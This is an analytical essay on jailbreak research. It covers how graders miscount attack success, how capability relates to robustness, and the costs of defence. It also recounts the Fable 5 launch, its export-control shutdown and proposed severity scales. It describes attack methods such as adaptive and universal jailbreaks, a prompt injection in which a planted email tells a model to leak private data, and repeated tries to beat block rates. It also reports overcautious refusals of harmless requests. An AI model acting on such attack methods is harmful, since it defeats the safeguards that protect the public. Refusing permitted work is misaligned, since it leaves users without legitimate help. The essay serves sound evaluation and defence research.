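Red-teaming with a deadline has a related problem, because it measures only what attackers can do by that date. Participants spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, but UK AISI broke them after months of work on a single automated attack.

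Designers who test their own defence have less reason than a rival to keep looking for a better attack when the first ones fail. JBShield, RTV and MTK all did well in their designers' own adaptive tests. Of the three, outsiders have run adaptive tests only on JBShield in the studies covered here.

A test gives strong evidence about a defence when the defence survives harsh conditions or fails under easy ones. The 0% for JBShield and the 88% against the four detectors are both weaker evidence than they look, though JBShield's later failure shows that its 0% does not hold in general.

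### Graders make mistakes in both directions

Researchers collect too many replies to read, so they usually have another model decide which attacks worked. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight models the same 900 replies and the same instructions for sorting them. The models' estimates of the share of replies that complied with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

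The three lowest estimates came from small models, which researchers often choose because they are cheap to run. These models tended to classify a harmful answer as an evasion if it was framed as fiction or history. On a second set of 900 replies, one of them found no compliance, so a failed defence could appear perfect with a grader like this. It still agreed with a stronger grader on 78% of replies, because most were plain refusals that both could recognise.

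Some grading errors make attacks look stronger than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* starts with 6,642 replies that one automated grader had marked as harmful. People agreed with it on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other graders were right only slightly more than half the time. The replies were unusually hard to judge because the selection left out everything the first grader had marked as safe.

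Grader error distorts results most for attacks that make many attempts and stop when the grader accepts one. If a grader wrongly accepts one harmless reply in a thousand, it would accept about ten in 10,000 attempts, even if the model never complied. In a comparison on a small model, one such attack looked like the strongest but became the weakest once the researchers corrected for grader error.

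Two measures show which way a grader leans. Precision is the share of its reported successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that it finds. Together they give

reported successes ÷ real successes = recall ÷ precision

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared graders with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for this task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would count about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65, so they would count between 6 and 80 successes for every 100 real ones.

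Better graders exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two sets of replies that people had labelled. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and checks the reply against each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. A grader that gave a single overall verdict did much worse on the second set, which contained no outright refusals, and more than a third of the successes it reported there were wrong.

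The graders also use different definitions of success. One counts a relevant reply as a success even if it gives only part of the requested information, while another scores how specific and convincing the reply is. Two papers can therefore report different success rates for the same replies even if both graders work as intended.

Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their successful attacks had not merely exploited the scoring. Grader error is therefore unlikely to explain their main result, though people can also disagree about borderline replies.

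### Forbidden output and useful help

Even a perfect grader of compliance would not show whether an answer helps the attacker. The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would not run.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure usefulness without judging dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

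tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 45% with one, the tax, meaning the share of accuracy lost, is 50%. The attack with the highest tax removed 92% of the model's accuracy in mathematics, while others that got past refusals about as often reduced it very little. Judged by success rate alone, a nearly useless attack can therefore look as good as a dangerous one.

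Newer results are less reassuring. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on multiple-choice science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost only 7.7%. UK AISI's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

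Answering multiple-choice questions is easier than carrying out a long project. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

### A checklist for reading a success rate

Bin Safi proposes that researchers report eight things alongside any jailbreak rate, including the exact grader and its instructions. *Breaking the Assumptions* proposes a short audit for developers. A reader with only the finished paper can ask seven questions.

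The table applies them to work by Mo and colleagues, whose defence is a string of 15 tokens that the developer adds before every request. They report that it cut the success of advanced attacks to "nearly 0%".

| Question | Answer for this paper |
|---|---|
| What does the percentage count? | Successful jailbreaks, averaged over five attacks: 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and 0.8% on Llama-2-7B |
| What was the rate without the defence? | 70.8% on Vicuna-7B and 32.6% on Llama-2-7B |
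| Did the attacker adapt to the defence? | These figures come from five published attacks |
| What could the attacker see? | Mo and colleagues aimed to resist attackers who can't see the defence |
| What happened to harmless requests? | Scores on two general tests barely changed, but those tests don't count wrongly refused requests |
| What counted as success? | Getting past the model's training or the defence, whether or not the answer was useful |
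| Who ran the test? | The designers |

The result is good evidence that the string stopped these five attacks on two small models. On Llama-2-7B, though, a simple safety reminder brought the rate down to 1.4%, so the string added little. The reminder did not help Vicuna-7B, where the string made a large difference. The paper's figures give little reason to expect the string to stop an attacker who targets it. RPO, a similar string, also did well in its designers' tests before Nasr and colleagues broke it.

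## Whether more capable models are harder to protect

The UK AI Security Institute has attacked leading models for long enough to see how their protection changes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of results. The institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time this took varied widely.

The clearest comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. The institute timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the older system, using a technique that was already public, and more than seven hours on the newer one, where a new technique was needed.

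If every new generation were harder to protect, we would expect the opposite. But two systems are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of other changes, and the institute links the improvement to safeguards that companies had added, including constitutional classifiers. Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, also calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. It depends on the attackers' skill and the techniques they already have.

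*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Star, reports that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In 2025, Davies said it took around 10 minutes to get one model to answer harmful requests outside biology. Strong protection may therefore have spread beyond biology, although the two figures come from different tests and probably different models.

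### What an R² of 0.097 means

The institute also looked for a general relationship between capability and robustness. It took attacks that people had written for a public competition on AI agents, worked out how often they succeeded against each model, and compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA, a standard capability benchmark. The R² between the success rates and the scores was 0.097.

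R² measures how much a straight line through the data improves on guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − (squared errors using the line ÷ squared errors using the average)

R² ranges from 0, when capability doesn't help predict robustness, to 1, when it predicts robustness perfectly. A value of 0.097 means that differences in capability account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Knowing a model's capability reduces the typical error in predicting its robustness by only about 5%, because the square root of 1 − 0.097 is about 0.95. For example, if guesses at attack success rates were typically off by 10 percentage points, knowing every model's GPQA score would reduce the error to about 9.5 points.

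Davies says that the more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, a direction that R² alone does not show. The data therefore don't support the idea that capability itself makes models easier to attack, though large differences in how much developers spend on safeguards could hide a modest effect.

### Four meanings of "scales poorly"

The claim that defences scale poorly can refer to any of four things:

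- **Robustness by default:** whether a more capable model is easier to jailbreak if the developer makes no extra effort to protect it.
- **Robustness after investment:** whether a developer who does make that effort can still make a more capable model hard to jailbreak.
- **Cost of defence:** whether protection takes more computation, more work or more blocked harmless requests with each generation.
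- **Harm per successful attack:** whether each jailbreak that gets through does more damage.

The evidence is different for each.

### Robustness by default: model size

The simplest way to test the effect of size is to attack models that differ in little else. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) with two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). All are small by current standards.

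Most of the tests involved classifying text, for example deciding whether an email was spam. The attacker added a short string to the text to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Without safety training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

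In the only test that involved refusing harmful requests, the larger Qwen models were consistently more robust. These models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it. Size therefore seems to help a model benefit from defences, but does not reliably protect it on its own.

### Robustness by default: the gap between attacker and target

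*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence that capability helps. The study used language models as attackers and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The 29 targets ranged from a model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. The attackers were open models whose safety training the researchers had removed so that they would not refuse to take part.

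Each attacker tried four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request, and the researchers kept the result of the best method. More capable attackers succeeded more often, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The target's capability accounted for most of the variation in its robustness, with an R² of 0.83 after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that were unusually hard to break.

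They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and converted each score *s* into

logit(*s*) = ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*))

which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The gap *δ* is the attacker's logit minus the target's. Across most of the targets, the middle estimate for the attack success rate was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × *δ* − 0.79

The table works this out for two attackers.

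| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Success of an attacker scoring 62% | Success of an attacker scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 91% |
| 62% | 31% | 68% |
| 80% | 9% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% |

An attack's success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. An attacker who never improves does worse against each new model, but if the attacker's capability score rises from 62% to 80% while the target's rises from 80% to 90%, the success rate stays at about 10%. Attackers can close the gap by switching to better models, and according to UK AISI's report, the best open models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Developers also have to worry about models they have already released, which stay the same while attackers improve.

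Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will also become less effective as models become more capable than people. They treat a person as an attacker who scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, which is a weak assumption because people apply what they learn from one success elsewhere and invent techniques that none of the four methods includes.

This difference probably explains much of the contrast between 0.83 and 0.097. UK AISI's figure is based on attacks by people, many of whom could share and reuse what worked. Panfilov and colleagues also included very weak models, which makes a relationship with capability easier to see because the range is wider. Neither study held safety training constant, so some of the robustness that Panfilov and colleagues attribute to capability may come from developers' extra safety work on their best models.

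### Reasoning, instructions and long prompts

Some abilities make a model easier to protect and others make it easier to attack, which may be another reason why overall capability predicts so little. Reasoning appears to help protect a model. Panfilov and colleagues report that Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found attacks succeed less often when the target reasons more before it answers.

A test by Cisco, which sells AI security products, supports the same conclusion. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked 15 closed models in conversations where the attacker could adapt after each reply. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed against 88.3% of attacks with reasoning off and 43.5% with reasoning on, a large improvement that still left it poorly protected.

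Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini models that were better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack. Their paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describes how Google DeepMind runs adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini. In a typical scenario, the attacker plants an email that tells the model to send out the user's private information. They also warn that a model can look secure only because it isn't capable enough to carry out the hidden instructions.

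These are prompt injections, so the result does not transfer directly to jailbreaks. But incompetence can protect a model from jailbreaks too, as it did when GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read the encoded requests that GPT-4 understood. Howe and colleagues also mention jailbreaks that fill a long prompt with examples of a model misbehaving, which often work better on larger models that can read longer prompts.

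Among current models from the same company, the more capable ones do not consistently resist attacks better. In Conley and Chang's conversations, GPT-5.4 failed against 24.7% of attacks, while its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, each failed against about 12%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed against 16.2% and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 against 13.5%. With only about 97 conversations per model, the difference between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance.

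F5, another security vendor, gives Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 nearly the same security score in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), at 97.4 and 98.0, even though Fable 5's average performance score is much higher, at 59.9% against 23.7% for Haiku.

Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and system instructions that a finished product would have, so their results are useful for judging the models' default robustness. Failure rates varied much more between companies than between models from the same company, ranging from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for Grok. Together, the studies suggest that capability gives a model some protection against weaker automated attackers but little reliable protection against people.

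### Robustness after investment

Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to recognise attempts at misuse and refuse. Davies thinks improvements have instead come mainly from companies' effort and spending. The best evidence is a comparison within a single model, where capability can't explain the difference. UK AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak the model for biological misuse, where the developer had concentrated its protection, and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

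The time needed to break a model also varies widely between companies. The institute broke some recent models in about 30 minutes and others in about five hours. It adds that more capable models may even be easier to attack if the developer neglects their safeguards, as Wei and colleagues' parity argument implies.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has since compared four leading models under identical conditions in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and computer security threats. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

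| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, gives the $14,000 figure. It is a statistical lower limit, because nobody can calculate the cost of finding a successful attack when none has been found. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted every combination. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore released more capable models without making them vulnerable to these attacks.

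xAI's record shows that progress can be narrow. Experts had found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and found none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as its predecessor or more. A newer and more capable model was thus better protected in one subject and no better in the rest.

Timm and colleagues used static tests, deliberately leaving out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, including the kind UK AISI used against Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2026. The two models with zeros in the table stopped a broad set of accessible attacks, but a determined attacker might still break them. The failures of Gemini and Grok are strong evidence, though, because simple attacks that competing models already stopped worked on them.

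Press coverage of another Cisco test seems to contradict the idea that biology is well defended. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, from July 2026, reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. It also gives attack success rates of 8% to 88% for 15 models. Those rates match those in Conley and Chang's report from May, which covers many kinds of harm, from profanity to murder, so they are almost certainly not success rates for biology.

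The five-turn result may still be correct. Getting some restricted information in one conversation is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, which is what UK AISI and FAR.AI look for. It is hard to know how serious the leaks were without details of the questions and answers.

The four early Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues excluded resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. The researchers attribute this to heavy safety training, so it is further evidence that effort on safety can outweigh capability. Later Llama models lost this resistance, so a company's newer models are not automatically as robust as its earlier ones.

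Davies also warns that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders have made progress. Investment has made the best-protected models harder to break, but so far none of them is unbreakable.

### The cost of defence

Howe and colleagues tested whether a defender can keep up by using more computation. They attacked a model, trained it on the successful attacks and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. This training took little computation compared with building the model. In the spam task, extra training equal to 0.001% of the original training computation cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%.

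Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that the total cost was higher. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time. The relationship is roughly

*A* = *c* × *D*^*s*

where *A* is the attacker's computation, *D* is the defender's, and *c* and *s* depend on the model. In every model they studied, *s* was less than 1. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. For a model of a given size, then, the attacker has the advantage when both sides increase their spending.

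The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This is a projection from small models, most of them classifiers, and it assumes that the defender has trained against the right kind of attack. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to slightly earlier, but models of every size lost that protection when the string came at the beginning.

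Training a model against attacks need not make it less useful. Shi and colleagues report that they made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. Purpose-built classifiers now take much less computation to run, even as the models they protect have improved, so computation is not the main obstacle to using them.

The effect on legitimate users is more worrying. Llama 2, one of the unusually robust models in Panfilov and colleagues' study, was also known for refusing harmless requests. More recently, The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Fable 5's wide safety margin in biology is another sign that developers accept more false positives when they think a model's abilities are dangerous. Developers face more pressure to block requests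 as models become more capable, but these examples don't show that false positives must rise, because better classifiers can reduce them.

Defence also takes skilled work. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment. Companies that start later can copy published methods, which should take less work than developing them, but they will still have to keep testing. If Panfilov and colleagues are right about human attackers, a growing share of that testing will need capable AI models.

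### Harm per successful attack

The strongest argument that defences scale poorly is that what a jailbreak can release depends on the model's abilities, which are growing quickly. UK AISI estimates that the length of computer security tasks that models can complete without help has doubled about every eight months. In another of its studies, people without a scientific background used either AI models or the internet alone to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan.

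Jailbreaks used to offset some of this danger by making answers worse. Zhu and colleagues compared weaker and stronger Claude models and found that this effect is fading. UK AISI likewise reports that its universal jailbreaks produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

A rough formula shows how risk can rise while defences improve:

expected harm = number of attempts × success rate × harm per success

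Suppose a developer halves the jailbreak success rate from one model generation to the next, but each successful jailbreak becomes three times as harmful. With the same number of attempts, expected harm rises by half. To keep it level, the developer would have to cut the success rate to a third of its previous level. Nobody has measured harm per success well enough to put real numbers into this calculation. Turning a workable plan into a weapon also takes much more work, and in late 2025 models still struggled with multi-stage simulated cyberattacks.

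If several models have the same dangerous ability, an attacker can also choose the least protected one. FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold. Open models are even easier to break, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its safety training.

UK AISI expects that dangerous abilities will eventually become available in models with poor safeguards, because building a model of any given capability keeps getting cheaper. On this view, strong safeguards on the most capable models give researchers time to use the new abilities for defence, and governments time to prepare, before those abilities become cheap and widely available.

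## How much protection is enough

Safeguards that only delay attackers may still be worth having, depending on the standard they have to meet. A strict standard allows no bypass at all, while a looser one accepts some successful attacks as long as they are rare, take a lot of effort or money, and do limited harm.

No current model meets the strict standard. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks and that people will probably find universal ones eventually. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that such weaknesses are inherent in machine learning, because no collection of training examples covers every possible request.

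Under the looser standard, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Rearranging the formula for expected harm then gives the success rate to aim for:

acceptable success rate = acceptable harm ÷ (attempts × harm per success)

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and each success does $50,000 of damage. If $5 million of damage a year is acceptable, up to 1% of attempts can succeed. If each success does $5 million of damage instead, the acceptable rate falls to 0.01%. To be 95% confident that a filter meets the 0.01% limit, testers would need to make about 30,000 attempts without a success, and their attempts would have to be as good as a real attacker's. For harm on the scale of a pandemic, the acceptable rate is too low for any test to confirm, so the two standards become hard to tell apart in practice.

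### Repeated attempts and account bans

The number of attempts an attacker can make matters as much as the chance that each one succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Now suppose the developer flags every failed attempt and closes an account at the third flag. The attacker succeeds only if one of the first three attempts works, and the chance of that is

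1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

The filter is equally leaky in both cases. The difference comes from noticing failures, which real systems do imperfectly. Some failed attempts look like harmless questions, and the model may turn others down without setting off a classifier. If the developer flags only a share *f* of failures, the chance of success before the third flag is

1 − [0.99*f* ÷ (0.01 + 0.99*f*)]³

| Share of failures flagged | Chance that an account succeeds before its third flag |
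|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 1% | 88% |

Monitoring that misses half of the failures therefore keeps most of the benefit, while monitoring that misses 99% of them keeps very little.

An attacker with 100 accounts gets 300 attempts again, even if the developer flags every failure, and the chance of success returns to 95%.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If a filter always blocks the same prompts, repeating a blocked prompt achieves nothing. But attackers learn from failures and can practise on another model, so their third attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. An attacker who copies somebody else's working prompt may need only one attempt.

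The rule also has to avoid closing innocent users' accounts. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. If all of those refusals were mistakes and each counted as a flag, a user who sent 1,000 requests a month would get a false flag every two months on average. About 1.4% of such users would get three or more in one month, so on a service with a million of them, the rule would close about 14,000 innocent accounts a month. Many would belong to people in technical subjects, where false positives are more common. A developer therefore has to review flags before acting or count only the most suspicious ones, and either choice gives real attackers more attempts before they lose their accounts.

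Anthropic designed Fable 5's defences to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to detect and shut down the ones that worked. It also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, a policy it says has real drawbacks in its dealings with them.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to a small group of Anthropic's partners for defensive security work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards have to prevent the public from using those abilities, so a serious failure could do more damage than the same failure in a less capable model.

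In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It also gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. Anthropic later published a guide to how the cybersecurity classifiers should handle four kinds of request. In the table, a penetration test is an attack that a company commissions on its own systems, and an exploit is code that uses a flaw to break in.

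| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
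| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying past flaws | Allow; any blocks are probably mistakes |

The work in the second row is a crime unless the target has permitted it, and the classifier cannot determine whether the target has. Within three days of the launch, many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

The wide margin made it possible to offer the model for everything else. At launch, the defence was practical for most users but much less so for security professionals, who lost access to the abilities most relevant to their work.

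### Amazon's report and the government's order

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior US officials about the model two days after its launch (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide use.

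The two sides give different accounts of the hours before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan's magazine, Fortune, that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

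Officials also gave more than one reason for the order. One told Axios that the Commerce Department had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, later told Congress that the decision rested on the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the US feared that the models would reach foreign spies. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised this with the company.

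There is a reasonable case for acting before anyone knows how serious a bypass is. The first person to find a weakness may see only part of it, and others may build on the discovery within days. If the underlying model could help someone attack banks or power networks, a delay could do far more harm than a short shutdown that later proves unnecessary.

Critics objected mainly to the way the government acted. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only on goods that pass through physical chokepoints, and software doesn't pass through them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for more information in a letter published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. A person close to Anthropic said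 the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Anthropic said it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, through a transparent process that Congress sets out in law. It objected to the recall of a widely used model over one narrow bypass, arguing that the same rule would halt new releases across the industry. That prediction is probably correct, because every model has narrow jailbreaks. Fable 5's defence was completely impractical for 18 days because of a standard that no defence can meet. Its classifiers had not become less effective or more expensive to run.

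### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government. Amazon's prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that plenty of weaker models could spot these flaws too, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

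This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, since a bypass that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extraordinarily strong.

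When Anthropic described the incident on 12 June, it mentioned only minor, known flaws. On 30 June it also mentioned the exploit code, while still calling the whole episode routine defensive work of a kind only the safety margin would block. But its own guide puts writing exploits in the high-risk category. The evidence suggests that the harm was small, but the classifiers had let through something closer to what Anthropic built them to stop than its description implies.

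### The repair and its price

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a review of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the retrained classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

An attacker could still get past a 99% block rate by trying repeatedly, but Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail to be useful, and hundreds of blocked requests would draw attention to the account.

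Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The system then sends those requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier prevented very little harm but inconvenienced many programmers.

This is the clearest example in the Fable 5 case of how pressure to stop every bypass can make a defence less practical. A developer that widens its filter after each narrow jailbreak will keep adding false positives, even when the jailbreak doesn't matter, so it needs some way to decide which jailbreaks matter.

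### A scale for severity

Anthropic has proposed such a method, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft covers only cybersecurity. It places a jailbreak on one of five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.
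- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find gets zero.

Reviewers add up the scores to get a starting level. They can then raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop at once and the jailbreak stays at level 0.

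One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find this flaw, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it. The jailbreak is therefore at level 0, and the reviewers don't need to score anything else. The same jailbreak would have ranked higher in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass belongs at level 0, provided that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is sound.

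CNAS proposes another scale that also covers breadth, danger and how many people could reproduce a jailbreak. It adds depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a whole conversation or a long task by an AI agent. Depth matters for hacking because an agent that keeps working is worth much more to an attacker than one good answer.

0DIN, a programme that rewards people who report jailbreaks, takes almost the opposite approach to other companies' models. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

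10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

where *V* is the share of companies affected, *M* is the share of models affected, *R* is how many subjects the technique works on and *F* is how dangerous the output is. Take a jailbreak that scores 0.5 on both *R* and *F*. If it works on one company in five and two models in ten, it gets 3.8 out of 10. If it works on all of them, it gets 7.

0DIN's formula counts how many models a technique can break, while Anthropic's reviewers ask whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. A technique that makes every model reveal well-known information could therefore get a fairly high score from 0DIN but stay at level 0 on Anthropic's scale.

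### Who gains from the baseline

Developers can reasonably set priorities by measuring harm against what other models can already do. Blocking a task on Fable 5 achieves little if an attacker can do it equally well with another model. Legitimate users also benefit, because developers have less reason to block such tasks. Anthropic argues that if many models can find a flaw, people are better off when Fable 5 can find and fix it too.

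AI companies gain at least as much, and several of those drafting the scale sell advanced models. A bypass that might otherwise lead to a recall drops to level 0 if rival models offer the same help. Developers of less capable models may benefit most. When more capable models already do a task freely, a jailbreak that unlocks it on a weaker model gives the attacker nothing new, so jailbreaks of the weaker model may never be scored as serious, even if its safeguards are poor.

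The people an attack would harm have less reason to accept this baseline. If five companies' models all give the same dangerous help, each company can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing to what the other four allow. The baseline also rises whenever someone releases a new ability without safeguards. Jailbreaks that unlock the same ability in other models are then rated less serious, even though attackers have more help than before.

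Somebody also has to choose the comparison models. Anthropic chose them in June, after the government had already acted. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and match the response to the risk, from a repair to cutting off public access. Officials would then have their own baseline, and a company would know in advance what kind of finding could lead officials to withdraw its model.

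### Biology after the launch

In biology, Anthropic began with an even broader block and then narrowed it. With advice from experts inside and outside the company, it rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, then retrained the classifier. The resulting update of 7 August cut diversions to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 can now interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms and help doctors with more of their clinical work.

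The alternative, according to Anthropic, was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. On this account, the wide margin was a temporary result of releasing early. The reduction took less than two months, which counts against the idea that false positives can only increase as models become more capable. But Anthropic gave no matching figure for resistance to jailbreaks. It says only that it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

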